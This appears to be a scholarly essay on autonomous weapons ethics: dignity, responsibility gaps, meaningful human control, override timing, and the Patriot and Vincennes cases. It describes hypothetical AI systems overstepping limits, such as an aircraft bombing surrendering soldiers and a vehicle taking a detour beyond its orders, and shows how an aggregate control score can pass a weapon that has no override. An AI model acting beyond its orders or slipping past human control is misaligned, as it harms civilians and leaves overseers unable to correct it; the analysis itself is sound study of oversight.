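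Landmines have the same property. Sharkey, who opposes autonomous weapons, concludes that they offend against dignity in several ways but aren't unique in this, and she advises other opponents not to rely on dignity alone. That seems right. The comparison with mines doesn't justify autonomous weapons, because someone troubled by both can consistently oppose both, and many states have banned anti-personnel mines. The comparison with artillery weakens the dignity argument more, because few people think artillery is wrong in itself.

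Part of the objection still holds if it is about the attackers rather than the victims. *Crimes of Dispassion*, a reply to the claim that these weapons would be more humane, argues that they dehumanise the people who use them as well as the people they kill, and that official authorisation and routine make this worse and weaken moral restraint. This psychological claim can be tested. Evidence that units with such weapons approve attacks more readily, or investigate fewer of their mistakes, would support it and also cast doubt on Arkin's fourth premise.

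### Killing for the right reasons

One of two objections in Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) is that nobody can write moral judgement down as a set of rules for a computer to follow. Reinforcement learning only partly avoids this problem, because somebody still has to write the reward function.

Their other objection would apply even to a machine that never made a mistake. A racist might join the army to kill members of some ethnic group, yet happen to attack only lawful targets. A sociopath might also keep to the law, though the killing has no moral weight for him. Neither does anything a decent soldier wouldn't do, but an army that recruited such men as a matter of policy would disturb most people. Purves and colleagues think a state that deploys autonomous weapons does something similar, since the machine can't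 act for moral reasons.

The natural reply is that a rifle has no reasons either, since the reasons belong to whoever uses it. Purves and colleagues answer that an autonomous weapon, unlike a rifle, chooses whom to kill. They accept the odd consequence that a landmine able to spare civilians would be open to an objection that doesn't apply to an ordinary landmine, even though the first might well be the better weapon overall.

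The argument therefore depends heavily on what "chooses" means. The warehouse cart's policy was a table of eight numbers, and nobody would say that the cart moved to the right for bad reasons. Philosophers disagree about whether a far larger network is different in kind. But as Sparrow observes, the more defenders of these weapons praise their capacity for complex decisions, the harder it is to believe that the weapons merely carry out an officer's intention.

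Purves and colleagues say their objection always counts against the weapon, but that a large enough improvement over human soldiers could outweigh it.

### Respect for the enemy

Sparrow begins from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's idea that, even in war, whatever one person does to another should be aimed at him as a person, so that he could recognise that it was directed at him. This helps to explain why soldiers may shoot an enemy but may not torture him. If an autonomous weapon selects the target, then arguably nobody has aimed the attack at the victim as a person.

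Sparrow acknowledges a gap in this argument, since the officer who launches the weapon could stand in the relation, just as she could with a cruise missile. He therefore argues from what using the weapon expresses. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no pain, but it is a war crime, and it is wrong because it shows contempt. Societies and periods differ over what counts as contempt for a corpse, but the duty not to show it varies much less. Sparrow cites a survey that found strong public hostility to machines that kill, and infers that using them expresses disrespect, whatever the officer feels. He thinks this is enough to justify a treaty that treats autonomous weapons as evil in themselves.

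Sparrow also admits that this makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer", because it depends on a convention, and conventions change. Arkin mentions that a pope banned the crossbow in 1139, and hardly anyone now thinks a crossbow bolt more disrespectful than an arrow. Alex Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, warns that disgust is an unreliable guide to ethics, since people recoil from harmless things and not from some harmful ones. If the public got used to these weapons, Sparrow's argument would weaken, and he would have to say either that the weapons were no longer disrespectful or that the public had become callous. To defend the second claim, he would need a standard of respect that doesn't depend on convention.

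### The soldier who declines to shoot

A sniper has an enemy soldier in her sights. He is a lawful target, but he is unarmed for the moment and carrying two mugs of tea back to a tent. She may shoot, but she can also decide not to. An autonomous weapon that matched him to its target profile would fire. Leveringhaus has roughly this loss in mind when he argues that a machine at the point of attack leaves people unable to revise a decision to kill.

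The law doesn't require the sniper's restraint, so a test of legal compliance would not record its loss or count the machine's decision to fire as an error. Such restraint can also matter on a larger scale. A government that wants to massacre protesters has to find soldiers who will do it, and sometimes they refuse. A machine that can't refuse removes that obstacle. Arkin himself lists this among the objections he has to answer: armed forces may be reluctant to let a robot refuse an order.

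But the discretion that lets soldiers spare the man with the tea also lets them shoot a prisoner, and Arkin's whole case rests on how often people misuse it. Nobody has good figures for lawful shots that soldiers chose not to take, so it's impossible to say whether mercy or abuse is more common. Mercy can also lead to deaths, since the man with the tea may kill somebody tomorrow. And many existing weapons, such as artillery, already remove the chance to reconsider. The argument for keeping human discretion is strongest for weapons that spend a long time between activation and attack, because the situation can change while nobody is watching.

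In his 2022 chapter, Leveringhaus counts his own earlier argument among three that fail to show that autonomous weapons are morally repugnant, and he puts more weight on their unpredictability. People who deploy a weapon that may behave in unforeseen ways impose a risk on everyone near it, and they must justify doing so. The risk is greater if the weapon learns during a mission.

### What the arguments imply for the override

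These arguments lead to different rules. The table gives the most natural reading of each and assumes that the human role is real rather than nominal.

| Argument | Weapon attacks by itself, a person can veto | A person approves every attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer civilian deaths | Right if this arrangement kills fewest civilians | Right if this arrangement kills fewest civilians |
| Claim to a human decision | Forbidden | Allowed |
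| Right reasons | Still objectionable, though a person may have good reasons for letting an attack proceed | Allowed |
| Respect for the enemy | Depends on whether people see it as contempt | Probably allowed |
| Power to decline | Allowed if there is time to use the veto | Allowed |

The disagreement is mostly about whether a human veto is enough. Asaro requires a person to make an informed decision about each use of force, so a weapon that attacks unless somebody objects fails his test however quickly the operator can react. He adds that approval is worthless if a poorly trained person presses a button as targets stream down a screen. Leveringhaus wants people to be able to revise a decision, which a working veto allows. All sides say they want a standard usually called *meaningful human control*, but *Ethical and legal case against autonomy in weapons systems* notes that some duty-based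 arguments support especially restrictive versions of it. Two governments can therefore both endorse the standard but interpret it in incompatible ways.

The arguments also differ in which attacks they cover. Dignity, respect and mercy concern people, so they give little reason to require human approval before a ship's gun shoots down an incoming missile. A ban limited to weapons that target people would fit these arguments, but Article 36, which argues for such a ban, says it wouldn't be sufficient. An attack on a tank can kill its crew. Leveringhaus adds that a weapon programmed to attack vehicles can also kill bystanders as a side effect, which he finds more troubling than the deaths the weapon is meant to cause. In 2026 Wood and colleagues argued more broadly that a criticism of one type of military AI often doesn't apply to another. An argument against letting machines hunt for individual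 soldiers may not apply to a machine that finishes an attack on a gun battery an officer picked out.

### Half as many wrongful attacks, but different ones

In a hypothetical case, soldiers and a weapon system whose learning has been frozen each face the same 1,000 encounters on the roads around a town. The soldiers make 20 wrongful attacks, mostly frightened shots at drivers who failed to stop. The system makes 10. It holds fire when drivers fail to stop, but it mistakes farmers carrying irrigation pipes for men with rocket launchers, which soldiers who know the area seldom do. In two of the encounters, both the soldiers and the system attack wrongfully.

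Replacing the soldiers therefore prevents 18 wrongful attacks and causes eight new ones. On Arkin's view, that is a clear gain. In a talk reported by the Naval Postgraduate School, he said that a system that makes fewer mistakes than a human being would be a success. But these totals don't show how the errors are distributed or whether they can be corrected. One soldier's panic affects one checkpoint, while every copy of the system misidentifies pipes in the same way, so the wrongful attacks may all come in the same week of the growing season. Unlike fear in soldiers, though, engineers can correct this fault in every copy once they find it.

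The eight farmers could complain that they were safe with the soldiers and that somebody has exposed them to a new danger for the benefit of other people. The total doesn't reflect this. Sparrow discusses a report that civilians in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred drone strikes to operations by their own army, and he denies that choosing between two threats amounts to consent. Here the two groups wouldn't even share a preference, because the drivers would want the machine and the farmers would want the soldiers. But keeping the soldiers isn't neutral either, because it leaves the greater risk with the drivers, who outnumber the farmers.

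Asaro and Heyns object to the system's lawful attacks as well as its 10 mistakes, so the count doesn't settle the question for them. If the only alternative is soldiers alone, they must accept 10 more wrongful attacks per 1,000 encounters to keep the decision human, which is hard to defend to the drivers. Purves and colleagues can avoid that position because they allow a large enough saving of life to outweigh their objection. Leveringhaus would also want to know how many lawful targets the soldiers chose to spare.

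Under a third arrangement, the system could fire only when a person, judging independently, agreed that the target was lawful. A wrongful attack would then require both to be wrong, which would happen in two encounters out of 1,000, compared with 10 for the machine alone. In this case, Arkin's own premises support keeping the person, although the system would miss some lawful targets and respond more slowly. If the person simply approved whatever appeared on the screen, the figure would return to 10.

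Having the system refer only its doubtful cases might save the operator's time, but it would not refer pipes that it had misidentified with confidence. Sparrow doubts that this approach can work, because a machine that can't judge an attack can't be trusted to detect when its judgement is unreliable. He probably overstates the problem, since software may be able to flag an unfamiliar object even if it can't determine how to respond.

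The number of mistakes a human check prevents depends on how many of them soldiers would also make. If soldiers would also have made all 10 of the system's mistakes, an independent human check would have prevented none of them. Keeping the override can therefore be justified for one system and not for another with the same error rate, so a commander can't decide from a test that reports only that rate.

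## Who is responsible for what a weapon has learned to do

If an army fields that system and it kills a farmer carrying an irrigation pipe, his family will want to know who is responsible. If a soldier had shot him, an investigator could ask the soldier what he saw and why he fired. The system can't answer such questions, and no engineer wrote a rule telling it to attack people with pipes. Some philosophers conclude that it would be unfair to blame any person for the death, because a learning machine caused it. They call this a *responsibility gap*. A human override is meant to ensure that somebody could have stopped the attack, but it doesn't address every cause of the gap.

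### Why learning matters

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, meaning they know the relevant facts and are free to act differently. He argues that the manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through the operating manual. The operator can predict from the manual what the machine will do, and accepts responsibility for it by switching the machine on. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is at fault. A candle maker is therefore to blame if a candle explodes, but not if someone burns down his house with one.

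A machine that learns may stop behaving as its manual describes. Matthias imagines an office lift that uses reinforcement learning to shorten waiting times. It leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. Nobody in the building gave a command that caused the delay. The manufacturer can say that the lift had adjusted itself to the building's traffic, so nobody at the factory could have predicted what it would do that day. The delay wasn't a defect either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to try some things that turn out badly.

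Matthias considers two solutions and rejects both. One is to have a person supervise the machine, but he thinks this is impossible when the machine has better information than the person or works too fast to follow. The other is a statistical guarantee, such as a promise that 97% of lifts will run close to their best. He argues that this doesn't rule out errors, so it can't settle who is responsible when one happens.

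His argument applies best to a system that learns in use. He writes that reinforcement learning removes the distinction between training and operation, which is true of his lift but not of a frozen weapon. Some of a frozen weapon's mistakes will still surprise its testers, but their findings about how often and in what conditions it fails stay true until somebody changes the weapon.

### The programmer, the commander and the machine

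In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies the problem of responsibility to weapons. He imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their arms. The aircraft has not malfunctioned; it may have calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be tried for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who could be tried instead.

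If the programmers warned the buyer that the weapon might attack the wrong targets, they can say the buyer accepted the risk. If the weapon has since learned from experience, they can add that they neither predicted nor controlled how it changed. Sparrow compares holding them responsible to holding parents responsible for children who have left home.

Armed forces usually hold the commander responsible, just as an artillery officer answers for shells that land off target. Sparrow accepts this for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But he thinks a weapon that really chooses its own targets is different, because the commander's orders influence its actions without determining them. At some point, he argues, it becomes unfair to punish the commander for the weapon's choices.

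Punishing the machine makes no sense unless it can suffer. Sparrow adds that a machine whose suffering mattered as much as ours would be a moral person, so sending it to fight in place of soldiers would only put different lives at risk.

Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths. Relatives of the dead are entitled to know who decided and why, and courts can't try war crimes without a defendant. He concludes that using self-learning autonomous weapons is unfair either to the people they might kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

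Sparrow's case against blaming the commander depends on the weapon acting for reasons of its own. He describes future weapons with something like beliefs, desires and values. If a trained policy has nothing like these, the weapon is only unpredictable, and by Sparrow's own account the officer who uses it is in the same position as the artillery officer.

Learning still creates a difference between the two officers. The artillery officer can look up how widely her shells scatter at a given range, so she knows the risk she is taking even though she doesn't know where the next shell will land. An officer with a well-tested frozen weapon has similar but less complete knowledge of the risk. If the weapon learns in use, her test figures describe an earlier version, so she may not know even roughly what risk she is taking.

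### Deciding in advance how much failure to accept

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who make real decisions but don't understand enough to bear the blame for them. Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, disagree with Sparrow and think the comparison shows that someone else is to blame. Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, abducted children in and around Uganda and armed them. He and his lieutenants are clearly responsible for the people those children killed, because giving a dangerous task to someone who isn't fit for it is itself a serious wrong.

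This argument is convincing about reckless commanders, but it is less helpful if the weapon passed every reasonable test and still killed a farmer. For such cases Simpson and Müller borrow an idea from engineering, the *tolerance level*, which is how reliable a system has to be, given its benefits, its costs and who bears the risk. If a bridge designed for vehicles of up to five tons collapses under a seven-ton lorry, the driver is responsible. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is responsible, and probably the inspector too. But if it collapses in a flood of a kind expected once in 300 years, there may be nobody to blame, because a stronger bridge would have wasted money that could do more good elsewhere.

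With some products, a single failure doesn't show whether the product meets its standard. Simpson and Müller use the malaria drug mefloquine as an example. If regulators accept hallucinations in one patient in 1,000, only records from many patients can show whether the drug is within that limit.

A weapon would need the same kind of records. Suppose a government tolerates 10 wrongful attacks in 1,000 encounters, the error rate of the system on the roads around the town. Twelve wrongful attacks in the first 1,000 encounters would be weak evidence of a breach, because a system that exactly met the standard would do at least that badly about 30% of the time. With 16 the chance falls to about 5%, and somebody ought to investigate. (Both figures assume that the encounters are independent.)

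Setting a tolerance level also addresses Matthias's complaint about statistics. The figure doesn't show who is to blame for a particular death, but somebody chose it and can be asked to defend it. That person may have chosen well, and Simpson and Müller accept that nobody will be to blame for some deaths. They think it matters more whether the weapon distributes risk fairly. The farmers' case shows why an average error rate can't settle that question.

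Their proposal works much better for frozen weapons than for those that learn in use. Regulators can license a drug as a type because every pill is the same. Copies of a frozen weapon are similarly alike if they run on the same hardware. But if each copy learns from its own missions, the copies soon differ, and regulators can infer little about one from the records of another.

### What the commander controls

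Himmelreich (2019) challenges a different part of the argument for a responsibility gap, the assumption that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon does harm. An officer who could have decided not to launch the weapon had some control over whether it killed anyone. Himmelreich takes this as a step towards the more general view that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command.

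Wood (2024) argues that in almost all cases one or more people are obviously responsible for the decision to deploy a weapon and for everything that follows from it. "Everything" is too strong. If the manufacturer hid the test in which the system attacked men carrying pipes, the officer who relied on the remaining tests is hardly to blame for the farmer's death. But if she knew that the system made 10 wrongful attacks in 1,000 encounters and deployed it anyway, she bears some responsibility for the deaths. She has to justify taking that risk, even though she didn't choose who would die.

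Wood's earlier taxonomy of these gaps, *Autonomous weapon systems and responsibility gaps* (2023), helps to separate the questions people ask after a wrongful death. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* distinguishes causal, moral and role responsibility. In the farmer's case, the weapon caused the death. There may be a gap in moral responsibility, because if everyone took reasonable care, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Role responsibility remains, since it was somebody's job to test the weapon and somebody else's to decide where it would operate, and both can be required to explain what they did.

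The state itself may also be responsible. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, point out that international law treats the conduct of a state's armed forces as the state's own, whether a person or a machine carried out the act. So a government can owe the farmer's family compensation even if no individual has done anything wrong. This wouldn't satisfy Sparrow, who wants someone who can be punished. Oimann and Tollon, in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, trace much of this disagreement to an older dispute about how much attitudes such as resentment matter to responsibility. A ministry can give the family a truthful explanation and compensation, but if the family needs a person whom it would be fair to resent, an apology from the ministry may not close the responsibility gap.

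### When the operator takes the blame

The wrong person can also be held responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for an operator who is blamed for a failure in a system he barely controlled. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

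One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the airliner's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in a situation they didn't understand. They stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but years of reliable automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand, and "pilot error" is a poor description of that part of the cause.

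A weapon with a human veto could easily produce the same result. Suppose the operator has three seconds to review an image in which the software has labelled a farmer's pipe as a rocket launcher. He doesn't object, and the weapon kills the farmer. The log records that a qualified person had the chance to stop the attack. The army can discipline him and close the case without asking why the system confuses pipes with launchers, or who decided that three seconds was enough. Sparrow worried that officers would be blamed for weapons they didn't control. If Elish is right, the blame may fall on someone even more junior.

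### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, while pressing the British government to explain its policy on autonomous weapons. The government had said its weapons would always be under human control. Article 36 used the word "meaningful" to demand an account of what that control would consist of and to exclude a token role. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes developed the idea in a 2016 briefing paper for the group. According to Nayak and colleagues, Roff and Moyes's test is whether a person exercises deliberate judgement over each engagement.

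*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports four requirements that recur in other definitions of the phrase. Operators need training and enough information to make informed decisions. They also need a way to intervene and the time to use it. The weapon has to be predictable and well tested, and a system of accountability must cover it from design to retirement. An override gives operators a way to intervene, but it does not ensure that they have time to use it or that the other three requirements are met.

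In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave what Nayak and colleagues call the standard account. They drew on the theory of responsibility that Matthias had cited, John Fischer and Mark Ravizza's, but used it to work out how people could keep control of an autonomous system. Their first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. The second, *tracing*, requires that the system's acts lead back to at least one person who understands what it can do and accepts that others may rightly hold her responsible. Both conditions can be met without anyone watching a screen, and having someone watch one does not guarantee that either is met.

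On the roads around the town, the relevant reason to attack a man is that he is taking part in the fighting, but the frozen system responds to a long tube on his shoulder. In places without irrigation, a man carrying a long tube is usually a fighter, so the system's test results look good. Among farmers, the tube may be an irrigation pipe, and the system fails to track the relevant reason. Testers could check for this by changing one detail at a time, showing the system the same man with a launcher, with a pipe, and with his hands in the air and the launcher on the ground. If the system tracks the right reasons, its decision should change when the man's legal status changes, but not when only the shape does.

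Tracing depends on what particular people know. A commander can satisfy it if she has studied the system's tests and keeps it away from farmland because of them, but not if she has heard only that it outperforms soldiers. An engineer may understand the network fully but not know that the army plans to use it among farmers. If one person knows about the fault and another knows where the system will be used, but they never speak, neither understands the risk.

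If a weapon keeps learning in use, its tracking, or how well it responds to the relevant human reasons, might improve. After enough corrections, it could learn not to attack people carrying pipes. It could also get worse if its reward is badly chosen. In both cases, tracing suffers, because it requires a responsible person who understands the system, and a commander who studied the weapon on Monday may not understand it by Thursday. She could promise to answer for whatever it becomes, but she still wouldn't understand it. A victim's family could be told who was responsible, and that person might resign, but she would have had no better idea than they did of what the system would do. A learning weapon can therefore become better at choosing targets while the people in charge lose the understanding that tracing requires. To prevent that, somebody would have to limit its learning to changes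 the commander already understands, or examine each change before it takes effect.

### From controlling the weapon to commanding the mission

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They model it on mission command, a practice with roots in the Prussian army. Under mission command, a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. They argue that constant supervision defeats the purpose of an autonomous system and gives the enemy a radio link to attack. They also argue that there is no responsibility gap, because a chain of human decisions always leads to the weapon's deployment.

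Their example is a fictional evacuation rather than an attack. An uncrewed vehicle has to carry a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander chooses one of three routes, tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed, and orders it to notify him with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the best detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway. The commander learns of it partway through and approves.

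Hepworth and colleagues present this as the initiative expected of a good human subordinate. For an evacuation it may well be the right decision, since the soldier could die while the vehicle waits for a signal. But a commander can't usefully approve an attack after it has killed somebody. A weapon would need an instruction for when it reaches a limit and nobody answers, and for most attacks the sensible instruction is to hold fire. Whoever writes that instruction makes a large part of the decision. In the story, the commander's order doesn't cover that situation.

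Mission command also works among people partly because subordinates answer for how they use their freedom. A lieutenant who exceeds her orders and shoots prisoners can go to prison. As Sparrow argued, the vehicle can't be punished, so someone else has to bear its share of the responsibility. Hepworth and colleagues would hold the whole military unit accountable, which makes it harder to hold any particular person responsible. They also have the vehicle review the mission afterwards to improve its own systems. If that review changes the vehicle's policy, the next commander will be using a policy that nobody has certified.

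Still, the proposal has the merit of placing responsibility with the person who sets the purpose, the area and the limits, because those are often the important decisions. It fits a well-tested system that no longer learns and whose commander knows how it fails. Such a commander in effect has to meet the tracing condition, so command requires much of what "control" was supposed to guarantee.

### Can control be a number?

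Nayak and colleagues try to measure meaningful human control over cyber weapons, using a method that could apply to any autonomous weapon. They score five parts of control from 0 to 1, multiply each score by a weight, and add up the results. Override has the largest weight, 0.30. They call the weights illustrative and don't claim to have derived them from data.

Suppose a weapon is perfect in every other respect but nobody can stop it once it starts.

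| Part of control | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the system | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Predicting its actions | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Overriding it in real time | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Having time to intervene | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Auditing its decisions afterwards | 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| **Total** | **1.00** | | **0.70** |

With no override, the weapon scores 0.70, higher than any of the 11 real cyber operations that Nayak and colleagues scored, the highest of which scored 0.66. It gets 0.10 for the time available to intervene, though there is no way to intervene.

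Their pass mark rises with the chance that the target is civilian. If π is that chance for the most doubtful target, then at their chosen settings

pass mark = 0.7 × π + 0.28

so a score of 0.70 passes whenever π is 0.60 or less. The weapon would pass even for a target that is more likely to be civilian than not.

Nayak and colleagues recognize that a total can hide a weakness. In a note, they require each part of control to meet its own minimum, which is about 0.93 for override, and the weapon with no override fails that check. But only the separate check reveals the failure, so an official who sees only the total could be badly misled. Adding the scores treats the parts of control as substitutes, when some of them are useless without the others. Multiplying the scores would at least give this weapon a zero.

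The scores can also change depending on who or what applies the rules. Nayak and colleagues invented a well-governed defensive system to show that a system could pass, and scored it 0.91. When three separate runs of a language model applied the same rules, the system scored between 0.80 and 0.82, below the 0.875 it needed for targets with an 85% chance of being civilian. They report this and call the result the weakest claim in the paper, but a procurement office that favoured a particular weapon might be less open about such a discrepancy.

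### What an override does to responsibility

Two operators could have the same veto over the system on the farm roads but differ in how responsible they are for its mistakes. One knows that it confuses pipes with launchers, has a minute of clear video, and won't be punished by her superiors for refusing an attack. If she lets the attack on the farmer go ahead, she is partly responsible for his death, and explaining why requires no new theory of responsibility. The other has three seconds, a blurred image and a label that reads "launcher", and nobody has told him about the fault. His veto makes him easier to blame but not much more responsible. Finding out how often real operators resemble the first rather than the second requires experiments on human attention and reaction time.

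Sparrow described a version of this problem in 2007. He expected that requiring human approval for each attack would avoid the responsibility gap for a while, until the speed of combat and the weakness of radio links led armies to drop the requirement. He also pointed out that a pilot who makes the final decision may depend on a display in which software has already marked each aircraft as friend or foe. If the software marks an aircraft wrongly and the pilot relies on that marking, it is again unclear who is responsible.

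An override can make an operator responsible for a single attack, if the operator has the knowledge and time to use it. But even a well-informed operator isn't responsible for what the weapon has learned, because other people chose the reward, approved the tests, decided how many wrongful attacks were acceptable and sent the system to a farming district. Those people should put their names to their decisions before the weapon goes into service, along with whoever permits any later learning. If nobody both understands the current version and is willing to answer for it, the army shouldn't field the weapon, even with an operator who can veto its attacks.

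## Whether a person can step in effectively

The operator with three seconds and a blurred image had little chance of saving the farmer, but more time isn't always enough. In 2003 an American missile crew had about a minute to decide and still fired at what turned out to be a British jet.

To override a weapon effectively, an operator needs five things at once: a warning that the attack may be wrong, time to act on it, information that the machine lacks or has misread, a working link to the weapon, and the authority to refuse without asking a superior who can't answer in time. Without the information, she'll probably repeat the machine's mistake. If each of the five were present in 90% of cases, independently of the others, all five would be present in only about 59% (0.9⁵).

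### A time budget

When a weapon is approaching, the time an operator has to decide is what remains after the other steps in the response. Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile 20 km away, and the ship has to hit it before it comes within 2 km. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile covers those 18 km in 60 seconds. If the software takes 5 seconds to confirm the track, the interceptor takes 3 seconds to reach the 2 km point, and the operator takes 2 seconds to carry out her decision, she has 50 seconds to decide.

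decision time = (detection distance − last safe distance) ÷ speed − time for the other steps

The table applies the formula to three threats, with invented but plausible figures.

| Threat | Detection distance | Last safe distance | Speed | Time to cover the gap | Other steps | Time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic missile | 20 km | 2 km | 300 m/s | 60 s | 10 s | 50 s |
| Supersonic missile | 20 km | 2 km | 900 m/s | 20 s | 10 s | 10 s |
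| Small drone | 500 m | 100 m | 50 m/s | 8 s | 7 s | 1 s |

The drone is by far the slowest of the three, but it leaves the least time because soldiers notice it so late. The drone's row assumes a gun whose rounds arrive almost at once. If five missiles arrive together, one operator has 10 seconds for each if they are subsonic and 2 seconds if they are supersonic.

The American advocacy group ARI argued in 2026 that people need at least about 3 seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving up to about 7 seconds. This estimate rests partly on a study of drivers in automated cars, so it is only a rough guide for weapon crews. ARI wants Congress to require at least 5 seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with exceptions for defensive systems that must respond faster.

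A ship under attack must respond before the incoming weapon arrives, but an attacker can often choose how long to wait. A munition circling over a parked lorry can usually wait a minute for a person to decide whether to strike, though this uses fuel and the lorry may drive off.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The American Patriot air defence system can run in semi-automatic mode, where it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it. Its software follows written rules rather than a learned policy, but in automatic mode its crew has the same job as anyone with a veto over a self-learning weapon would have. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), the engineering psychologist John Hawley draws on more than 35 years of work with such systems to describe how badly that job went in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

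On 22 March a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The Tornado didn't answer the electronic query that identifies friendly aircraft, probably because of a power failure its crew didn't know about. The battery fired and killed both men on board.

The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports the British inquiry's findings that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and that the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they relied on a radio relay through a nearby battery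 and couldn't see the wider airspace picture.

ARI puts the time available at less than 10 seconds. The British figure is more credible because the inquiry had witness statements from both sides. If the British figure is right, ARI's five-second minimum would have changed nothing. The crew's main problem was that their screen showed no sign of a mistake, and they had little other information to check it against.

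After this, commanders tried to add a second check before firing. They left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. He had forgotten, or never knew, that the batteries under him were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker searched for the ballistic missile and instead found a US Navy F-18, whose pilot died.

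An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he hadn't stopped the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair because the crews had followed their training. The case fits Elish's warning about operators who take the blame for a system's failures.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted some 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft during the campaign and nine Patriot engagements of enemy missiles. Patriots also shot down two friendly aircraft. That is about one for every 20,000 flights, but 18% of the system's 11 engagements. A crew member who judged the system by everything on the screen would have had good reason to trust it, but someone deciding whether to stop a launch needed to know what share of its engagements were against friendly aircraft.

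The board considered the missile defence itself a substantial success, because Patriots engaged all nine missiles and none caused damage. It concluded that the largely automatic procedures suited a heavy missile attack, which Iraq never mounted, and recommended more operator control.

As a harsher immediate remedy, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for units to get permission, so in Hawley's view the order effectively removed Patriot from combat. The troops it was supposed to protect were lucky that no more missiles came.

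### The Vincennes

People can also make a mistake that the machine hasn't made. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed 290 people. The airliner was climbing inside a civilian air corridor at an ordinary speed, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tragedy Without Blame*, the ship's computer screens showed this clearly. But the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats, repeatedly told their captain that an enemy fighter was descending towards them.

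The software contributed to this mistake, along with the people who misread the system. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* explains that the captain asked for an update on the aircraft by its track number, 4474. By then, the ship's computer had given the airliner a different number and reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. The answer he got, that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, described the jet instead of the airliner.

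Another American ship, the USS Sides, also had the airliner on its radar. Its captain correctly judged that the plane was civilian and apparently had time to tell the Vincennes. He kept his assessment to himself because he assumed that the Vincennes, with its superior equipment, had a better picture than he did.

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*, the Vincennes fired when the airliner was 9 miles away. At the closing speed of 360 knots given in the Navy's history, the airliner was still roughly 80 to 90 seconds from the ship. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the captain "never received the clear evidence that he thought he needed" to establish that the aircraft was not hostile (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*). In other words, the captain would fire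 unless something proved the aircraft harmless. An operator with a veto is in much the same position, since doubt alone doesn't stop the attack.

The case suggests that human involvement can introduce errors as well as remove them. Simple software that compared successive altitude readings would have detected the climb. But nobody knows whether an automatic system would have held fire, because the aircraft also failed to answer repeated radio warnings.

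### How often people defer to machines

After the Patriot shootdowns, the general in charge of the Army's air defence branch complained of an "unwarranted trust in automation" among crews, according to the Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. Psychologists had studied this kind of trust for years, mostly in aviation and process control. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010) and found that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. This happens to both experts and novices, and simple practice doesn't prevent it. People also miss problems that the automation fails to flag and follow its advice when it is wrong, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevent these errors.

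Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested deference in a national security setting by giving about 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task with advice from either a person or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short course on AI might therefore make an operator rely too much on its advice until she has had further training.

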